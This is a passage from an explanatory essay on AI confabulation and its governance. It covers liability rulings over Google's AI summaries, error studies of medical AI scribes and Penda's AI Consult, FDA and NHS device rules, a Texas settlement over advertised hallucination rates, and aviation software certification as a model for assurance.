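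The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process the email and sent them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information. Eventually the summaries changed, and some warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google said that the danger had passed, but the judges thought that nobody could rule out the old claims returning with the algorithms in use. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Correcting the summaries about one publisher does not show that Google has started checking those about everybody else.

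The order applies only to future conduct and awards no damages for customers the publisher may have lost. According to the security association ASIS, Google plans to appeal and says that the overwhelming majority of its summaries are accurate. Other German claimants have been less successful. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* mentions a 2025 case in which a Frankfurt court accepted that a false summary could be unlawful but found that the disputed summary was not false. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trademark claim over AI texts that recommended cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that those texts largely repeated the search results, with a link for each statement. In both the Munich and Berlin cases, Google's legal position depended on how closely its AI had kept to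 the sources.

### What a fault standard does to engineering

A court applying a fault standard has to decide whether the company had reasonable layers in place, so judges set engineering requirements case by case. Learned Hand gave a rule for this in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is at fault if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. In the earlier notation, this means leaving out any layer for which *d* × *H* > *c*.

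A hypothetical example shows how this differs from strict liability. Suppose that a chatbot without layers does 15 cents of harm per answer on average. A standard checker costs 2 cents per answer and reduces the harm to 5 cents. A newer layer costs another cent and reduces it to 2 cents, but no other company uses it, so a court would not expect it. If every injured person sues and recovers the full loss, the company's costs in cents per answer are as follows:

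| Layers | Cost under a fault standard | Cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| Checker | 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Checker and newer layer | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Under the fault standard, the company buys only the checker, because the newer layer would cost it a cent and save it nothing. Under strict liability it buys both, which is also the cheapest outcome for everyone combined. Safeguards are no defence under strict liability, but the company still has a reason to install them, and to look for ones that judges don't yet know about, because they reduce the number of people it must pay.

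The Hangzhou court's worry about innovation has some basis too. A company that earns 4 cents per answer makes a profit under the fault standard but a loss under strict liability. Strict liability might therefore lead it to withdraw the service, even if each answer is worth far more to users than the harm that answer does. Under the fault standard, the injured people bear the remaining harm rather than the company.

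Strict liability is also less absolute in practice than in the table. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, though not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not harm to reputation, so it would not have helped the Munich publisher get damages.

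Another weakness of setting requirements through judgments is that engineers may not be able to find out what the requirements are. The Hangzhou judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so other developers could not read exactly which safeguards had satisfied the court. *Moffatt* came from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The Hangzhou judges also drew their standard only partly from liability law, relying as well on a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires AI providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate.

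### When lawsuits are enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell proposed choosing between liability and regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, how likely a lawsuit is, and what each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more about their models' errors than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A developer knows how often its model makes errors and what a checker would cost, while an official who sets a rule in advance may demand too much or too little. But a court also has to learn these facts, and in *Walters* it learned them largely from OpenAI's expert. A regulator that collects error reports from every company might also know more about rare errors than any one developer does.

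The ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a start-up with $2 million in assets sells a medical chatbot that could do $50 million of harm, it can pay for at most 4% of that harm, so its *s* cannot exceed 4%. This is much less of a problem when the defendant has assets like Google's.

Some chatbot errors are far more likely than others to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose a phone company's chatbot gives a million customers the wrong deadline for cancelling a free trial, and each loses $5. The total harm is $5 million, and a $200,000 program that checked dates against the company's records would have prevented it. But nobody hires a lawyer over $5, and even the C$125 in fees that Moffatt paid would far exceed the claim. If one customer in a thousand complains, and each complaint costs the company $50 including staff time, the company loses $50,000. That is 1% of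 the harm and a quarter of the program's price, so the company would lose money by buying the program.

Now suppose the same chatbot falsely tells one customer that a supplier is under investigation for fraud, and the supplier loses a $5 million contract. The supplier knows what it lost and can afford to sue. If the supplier has an even chance of winning, the company would pay $2.5 million on average, so a $200,000 checker that would have prevented the error is well worth buying. The harm is the same in both cases, but liability gives the company enough reason to prevent it only in the second.

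American class actions can combine many small claims into one suit, but terms of service often rule them out, and each user may have received a slightly different answer. A public authority can sue on everyone's behalf, as a state attorney general did over the error rates that a medical AI company advertised.

Even a large loss may never lead to a suit if the victim doesn't find out about the false statement. Anyone can read a libel in a newspaper, but a chatbot may repeat one in thousands of private conversations. An employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant and reads about an invented conviction may simply hire someone else. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted only nine libel claims over AI output in American courts by June 2026, though millions of people use these products every day. Many of the false statements probably did no harm, but more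 than nine probably did enough to justify a suit.

Liability costs little until somebody sues, while regulation costs every company money whether or not its product harms anyone. This advantage shrinks when errors are common, because each suit is slow and expensive. *Walters*, a case about one false summary, took almost two years to resolve.

Shavell concluded that many risks call for both lawsuits and regulation, and his framework suggests the same for confabulation. Lawsuits can deal fairly well with a serious false statement about an identifiable business, if the business learns of it and the developer can pay damages. They work poorly for small errors that reach many people, harm that nobody traces to a chatbot, and companies too poor to pay. A rule for those cases could require developers to publish error rates or keep records of answers, without telling them which checker to use. Such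 requirements would also make lawsuits easier to bring.

### Insurance

Insurance can help when a company is too poor to pay, provided the company has bought it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers among those now making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. A company whose general liability policy contains one may itself have to pay for its chatbot's false statements. Insurers have reason to be cautious, because they depend on their customers' losses being mostly independent. If 10,000 companies build products on the same model, one fault could produce 10,000 claims at once, which would be another common-cause failure.

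Other insurers sell cover for these errors. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London were backing a policy from Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems. Armilla tests a model before insuring it, and the policy pays if the model later performs worse than expected. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% might lead to a payout, but errors by a chatbot that had always been 85% accurate might not.

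Liability insurance moves the cost of an error from the company to the insurer, which by itself would weaken the company's reason to prevent errors. Insurers can restore that reason by charging less to companies with good test results and working safeguards. Insurers that do this are also setting engineering requirements, and they can do so before anyone is hurt. But companies buy liability insurance because they expect claims, so the market will probably stay small for errors that nobody sues over.

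## AI notes and advice in medicine

Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also keep a medical device off the market until its maker provides evidence that it is safe and works. But only some medical software counts as a device. A company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell AI that looks for tumours in scans, but not to sell AI that writes up a consultation. The same language model may be subject to device rules in one product but not in another, so medicine is a good place to see what such rules add.

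### Errors in AI-written notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record, which the doctor should then correct and sign. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested such drafts in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a British company that makes a scribe. They ran 18 experiments, each on 25 transcripts of mock consultations, mostly to test different instructions and workflows for OpenAI's GPT-4. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

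Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) stated something that the transcript did not support. The reviewers judged 84 of these (44%) to be major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and 17% of those omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a confabulation is more likely than an omission to be serious, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major ones, over three times the number of major confabulations. Omissions may also be harder to catch, because the doctor has to notice what is missing.

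Changes to the instructions had a large effect on the number of errors. An early version included a warning that every decision was "life or death". A later version replaced this warning with detailed style rules and an instruction to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no information. Major confabulations fell from four to one across the 25 notes, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. In another series of experiments, which used a fixed output format, major omissions fell from 61 to none. But major confabulations rose from four to 25 with one sensible-sounding change, in which the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list.

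The improvements may be smaller in practice, because the team used the same 25 consultations to revise its instructions and to score them. The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad versions, and the list-of-facts experiment alone produced 54 of the 191 confabulations. A hospital buys one version of a scribe, and its error rate could be well above or below that average.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an AI scribe in use at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 volunteer doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and confabulations in 11.5%. About 5% contained an error that could have done serious harm if the doctor had missed it, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain or a false statement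 that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, the whole trial would have produced about 400 such drafts.

The 11.5% doesn't mean that this scribe was worse than the one Tortus tested. The Tortus notes averaged 29 sentences, and 1.47% of sentences contained a confabulation, so about 35% of notes would contain at least one if confabulations were independent. The Californian doctors rated their own consultations from memory, usually some hours later and without a transcript, so they may have missed some errors.

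The main check on these notes is the doctor who reads the draft. Doctors typically changed 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. Two thirds of the rated drafts had no reported faults, so light editing doesn't prove carelessness. But one doctor changed 2% of the words on average and another changed 69%, so some probably read much more closely than others, or have stronger opinions about style. Taylor and colleagues counted errors in drafts, so their figures don't show how many reached the signed record.

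*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care", an obvious error. The same clinic also caught a cardiology note that mistakenly advised the patient to continue chemotherapy, which a tired doctor could more easily have overlooked and signed.

### An AI adviser in Nairobi

AI can also check a clinician's decisions. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built and tested AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes in the record while the patient is still there.

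The first version, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. The second version runs automatically each time the clinician finishes part of the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern. For a serious concern, it opens a red window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

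Making this work took a lot of ordinary engineering. Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions gave too many red warnings about missing details of the patient's history, and acknowledging one warning could set off another, in a loop. Until Penda added the green tick, clinicians also waited for warnings that never came. When many clinics used the tool at once, it became too slow to be useful, so engineers rewrote it to answer in under three seconds on average.

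Even then, many clinicians ignored it. Penda had given the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic, and ran it for the rest without showing them its warnings. In the first month, the two groups left serious problems uncorrected almost equally often. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and showed each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group that couldn't see the warnings.

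The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Outside doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. In the first month, treatment errors had fallen by only 4%, which could have been chance. The model was the same throughout, so the later gain probably came from the coaching and the faster software. Doctors still found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the tool showed a green tick for treatment.

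OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The raters didn't know which group each visit came from, which limited the scope for bias, but they agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. They also judged only the written record. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, and a tool that reminds clinicians to write more down can make care look better than it was.

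### Did patients get better?

A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result leaned in favour of the AI, but it could easily have been chance, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to one more. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

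Expert reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records. The two findings are compatible, because most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does. If wrong treatment caused a quarter of the failures and the tool prevented 13% of wrong treatments, the failure rate would fall from 2% to about 1.94%, or roughly three fewer failures in a group of this size. Detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients.

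Individual patients may still have gained a lot. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited the tool when she heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

The model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The tool is therefore worth having by the earlier arithmetic, at least before counting the cost of software and coaching. But much of the saving presumably goes to patients and insurers, who pay for the drugs, rather than to Penda.

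Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, clinicians fully followed only 20% and partly followed another 57%. Experts considered 92% of the warnings safe and appropriate, and thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about how far to follow them were unjustified.

Clinicians accepted bad advice too. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe a review of 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the first version of the tool. A panel of doctors found confabulations in 3.4% of the responses. In one, the tool read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The panel judged 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and 67 of those affected the final record. But the tool also led clinicians to remove a risk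 from their own notes in 118 visits. The researchers found no patient harmed by the bad advice.

Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. Either the tool had changed or, more likely, the two sets of reviewers had different ideas of what was unsafe.

### When software counts as a medical device

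American law defines a medical device partly by its purpose. Software can count as one if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software, including electronic patient records, administrative tools and some programs that advise health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by agency officials, gives four conditions that an advisory program must meet to escape device rules:

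1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

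In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave one answer instead of a list of options was a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the rules against such a program if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A program may therefore suggest a particular antibiotic based on symptoms and past treatment. But if it also analyses spectroscopy data to identify the bacteria, the FDA will still regulate it. The FDA will also still regulate a program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, rather than at some time in the future, because an urgent warning leaves the doctor little time to question it.

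The FDA's commissioner said the new guidance would cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that most of the agency's policy stayed the same. The single-answer programs are also still legally devices, so the FDA could resume enforcing the rules without asking Congress.

A tool like AI Consult would be hard to classify under these conditions. Its advice about a cough or a rash might well fall outside the rules. But the FDA treats software that warns of sepsis or a stroke as a device, and a program that reads every patient's record will eventually encounter a case of sepsis.

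AI scribes mostly fall outside the rules because their makers present them as record-keeping tools that leave diagnosis to the doctor. But a scribe that adds a made-up instruction to start aspirin has in effect recommended a treatment, whatever its maker intended.

General chatbots avoid device regulation for a different reason. The exclusion for advisory software covers only programs for health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and their carers. A company that sold a chatbot to diagnose patients' illnesses would therefore probably be selling a device, but one that sells a general-purpose chatbot and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice generally isn't, even if millions of them ask it about their symptoms. Patients may therefore be using the least regulated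 products, although they are the users least able to spot a wrong dose.

Britain treats scribes more strictly. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, software that only transcribes a consultation is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise it probably is. The supplier must then register it with the medicines regulator, at least in the lowest risk class. In that class the maker itself declares that the product meets the requirements, which is a much lighter check than independent approval before use. NHS rules also require the supplier and the hospital to identify what could go wrong and record how they will control it. These duties seem to influence engineering. Asgari and colleagues modelled their method for grading harm, from minor injury to multiple deaths, on the protocols for certifying medical devices.

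The American approach depends more on the doctor. The fourth condition requires that a professional *can* review the advice, and the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, which may help a careful reader. But being able to review advice doesn't ensure that clinicians do, and at Penda more than half of the harmful responses got past them. The FDA treats urgent decisions more strictly partly because it knows that people rely too much on automated suggestions, as some of the lawyers who filed invented citations did. For routine decisions, it assumes that the doctor has time to think. That assumption is optimistic for a clinic like Penda, where the median consultation lasts 11 minutes.

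### An advertised error rate in Texas

A state can also regulate what companies say about their products. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised hospital patients' condition and treatment, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised error rates below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal, and a hospital could hardly tell from them what the company had counted.

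In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. The state alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have broken its law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces agreed to explain clearly what such figures meant in any future advertising that used them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the company could instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years unless the state ends it sooner. Pieces paid no money and admitted no wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it stood by its rate and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

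The settlement left the true rate of severe errors in doubt. To be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At the £5 a note that Tortus paid its doctors, reading each summary once would cost £1.5 million. A company that had produced more than 5 million summaries may be able to afford that, but no hospital would do it before buying.

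The Texas law, like the rule on citations for English solicitors, lets companies choose their safeguards, and it applies whether or not the software is a medical device. If companies must define their error rates, hospitals can compare products, and companies have a reason to pay for better checkers. But the duty applies only to companies that advertise a figure. A cautious competitor could avoid it by publishing nothing, which would leave hospitals knowing even less.

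### Counting the errors that reach patients

Neither the FDA's exclusion nor the Texas settlement requires anyone to count the errors that remain after a doctor has signed the note. Researchers also seldom assess the risk to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review which found that only one of 30 such studies had analysed this risk.

Errors in a signed note can do harm long after the consultation. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen confabulations, some of them about drug allergies. Suppose a scribe invents a penicillin allergy and a busy doctor signs the note. Five years later, another hospital gives the patient a less effective antibiotic, and the infection lasts longer. The second hospital has no reason to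 suspect the note, and the patient never learns of the mistake. In the notation of costs and harms, *s* is close to zero for the scribe's maker and not much higher for the first hospital.

Hospitals could find many of these errors by comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations, if patients agreed and the hospital kept the recordings long enough. At £5 a reading, having two doctors each check the same 450 notes would cost £4,500. That sample would be too small to verify an error rate of 1 in 100,000, but it would easily reveal a problem as common as the one in California, where about 1 draft in 20 contained a potentially serious error. Scribe makers could run the same check across many hospitals and publish the results. Without a rule requiring these checks, hospitals have a reason to avoid them, because most of the errors they found would otherwise never have been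 traced to them.

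## Airliner software and approval before flight

An aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until it has estimated how often each dangerous failure will occur and persuaded a regulator that the estimates are low enough. By contrast, a hospital can use an AI scribe for years without anyone counting the errors that reach patients. People on both sides of the AI dispute cite aviation, David Robinson for its redundant safeguards and Dario Amodei for its binding regulation.

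In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies complete aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the dangers depend on the aircraft that the software helps to fly (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*).

### A limit for each kind of failure

The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, gives these approximate limits:

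| Kind of failure | Possible effects | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

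The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and split that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

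An aircraft type can therefore meet the limit and still have crashes. If airlines flew 5,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours each a year over 30 years, the fleet would fly 450 million hours. If each of the 100 failures occurred exactly as often as the limit allows, the type would have 45 catastrophic accidents. The FAA says that the numbers are not accident targets, and that it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

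A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe. Makers therefore need redundancy, such as a second flight computer that takes over if the first fails. To keep the two from failing together, engineers separate them, for example with different power supplies. The FAA treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. Under that rule, if three language models voted on an answer, their mistakes would count as a single failure, since studies of programs failing together give little reason to assume that the mistakes are independent.

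A backup is also useless if it has already failed and nobody has noticed. The FAA wants makers to eliminate such hidden failures where they can, and otherwise to find them quickly, for instance with a self-test before the first flight of the day. A chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 that the backup has already failed can be acceptable. If the main part fails once in a million hours, the pair meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours. A company that relies on a citation checker could use the same arithmetic to decide how often to test it with a citation known to be fake.

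### Three billion hours of testing

An aircraft maker can't show by testing that a failure is this rare. If a system fails once in a billion hours on average, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is about

e^(−*n*/1,000,000,000).

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than one per billion hours, the maker has to test for about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or about 340 years for a thousand. The count would start again whenever engineers changed the software.

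Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion using a more lenient standard. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Establishing a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would still take about 115,000 years of testing.

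Fixing each bug as it appears doesn't help much. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli show this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with data from an earlier experiment. A program failed on 98% of its inputs after one bug was removed, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after six were. The easily found bugs were removed first, and the rest showed up less and less often. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability a flight control system needs, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

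### What DO-178C requires

Since testing can't settle the matter, regulators rely mainly on evidence of how carefully a company developed its software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which companies and regulators wrote together. It is not a law, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lets a company show in some other way that its software meets the regulations. But a company that chooses DO-178C has to follow all the parts that apply.

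*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains the method using DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. DO-178C mostly adds supplements to it. Engineers give each piece of software a level from A to E according to the harm its failure could do. Level A software had to meet 66 objectives and level D software only 28. The objectives cover matters such as plans, reviews, tests and records, and people outside the development team have to do some of the checks. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests of that code.

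For level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose reverse thrust should work only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Engineers need one test with both conditions met and two more, each with a different condition unmet. They write the tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, either the requirements are incomplete or the code shouldn't be there.

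It isn't obvious why more evidence of correct code should lead to fewer failures per hour. Rushby connects the two with a simple inequality:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software has a fault × chance that faulty software fails.

Regulators of nuclear plants assume that the software has a fault and require enough testing to show that the fault rarely causes a failure. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that any fault will cause a failure, so they require development careful enough to make faults very unlikely.

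He doubts that the process achieves a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. By 2011 nobody had blamed a passenger crash on a software error, but software had contributed to several serious incidents, which suggested a failure rate of around one in 10 million hours or worse. He concludes that certification seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why. The companies' experience and the huge amount of flight testing may be part of the reason.

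### Near misses and repairs

Approval before flight also depends on what happens in service. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a maker can start with a feasible amount of testing. If careful development gives 95% confidence that the software contains no faults, *n* hours of successful testing can justify about 10*n* hours of service. A new aircraft type that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year therefore needs about 10,000 hours of tests, and a year without failures then helps to justify the next year of service. This works only if people report failures.

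In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines' pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. The FAA pays for it but doesn't see who sent a report, and pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

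Nobody was hurt in United's near miss, so nobody could sue, yet the report contained almost everything the TWA crew needed to know. Incident reporting has a large advantage over liability because it also covers errors that happened to do no harm. AI companies have no equivalent system for routinely telling competitors about such errors.

When an accident occurs, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline and the maker, but it can only make recommendations. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every American operator of an aircraft type to correct a fault, or ground the type. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep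 flying in the meantime.

### What made flying safer

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen almost 40-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Aircraft, training and rules all changed over those decades, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

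The ground-proximity alarm shows how engineering and regulation worked together. After the Virginia crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry an alarm that warned pilots when they were too close to the ground. Early versions measured only the height above the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In the 1990s, engineers produced a version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. According to Rushby, it has largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground, which used to cause half of all aviation deaths. Some American airlines began to install it voluntarily, and in 2000 the FAA made it compulsory, which extended the protection to passengers whose airlines might have waited.

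Comparisons between countries suggest that technology is only part of the explanation. Airlines almost everywhere fly Boeing and Airbus aircraft, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk per passenger was more than 30 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. Some countries in the most dangerous group have older aircraft and poorly equipped airports. But differences in training, maintenance and enforcement probably account for much of the gap, and a manufacturer can't build those into an aircraft.

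### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled, and had added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

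The MAX's software did what its specification required, as the Mars Polar Lander's did. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the software mistakes behind modern aircraft accidents have been in the requirements, never in code that failed to match them. They call the MAX a typical but egregious example, because Boeing did not deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

The rule against single failures should have prevented this, but it applies only to failures the maker has classified as catastrophic. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. That rating raised the acceptable failure rate 10,000-fold and allowed a design with one sensor. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

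The FAA's method is weak on crew error. According to its guidance, nobody can yet quantify the chance of such an error. The maker may assume that the crew will respond correctly if a warning is recognisable and the response isn't too much work. The MAX's pilots were poorly prepared to respond correctly because their manuals didn't describe MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which contributed to the omission.

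Oversight failed too. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft companies approve work on its behalf, and it had delegated much of the approval of the MAX to Boeing. Boeing employees were therefore judging their own company's work, and the company wanted a quick and cheap approval. In his 2011 paper, Rushby gives the case for this practice, which is that employees can know their system better than outside reviewers do and that using them puts more people on oversight. He also warned that outsourcing was already weakening the experience and safety culture the practice relied on.

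After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to the fault. The agency's analysis estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came four months later. The FAA grounded the fleet after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded until late 2020.

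The MAX case fits neither side's argument well. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion, so its *s* was high, yet the prospect of that loss did not lead it to use the second sensor. But Boeing also operated under one of the strictest approval systems in any industry. Congress tightened that system with a law in 2020. The FAA's current guidance implements part of that law by emphasising that makers should clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would have to react.

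### Why learned models do not fit the standard

A programmer can point to the line of code that prevents reverse thrust in flight. The behaviour of a language model or an image recogniser comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no particular number corresponds to a requirement. The program that runs the model is mostly multiplication and addition, so a single test may run every line and still show almost nothing about what the model will do with the next input.

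The requirements are also a problem. Engineers train a model to recognise runways because nobody can write down exactly what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather. The training examples then serve as part of the specification, and they may not include a runway covered in snow.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process into eight steps and find that much of it can carry over to AI. A company that puts AI into a particular product can still describe the setting, state what the product should do, list the dangers, set safety requirements and check that these cover the dangers. It can also write out the whole argument that the product is safe, so that outsiders can challenge it. It has trouble specifying how the model works inside and verifying that it works as specified. A developer of a general-purpose model also has trouble with the early steps, because it doesn't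 know where its customers will use the model.

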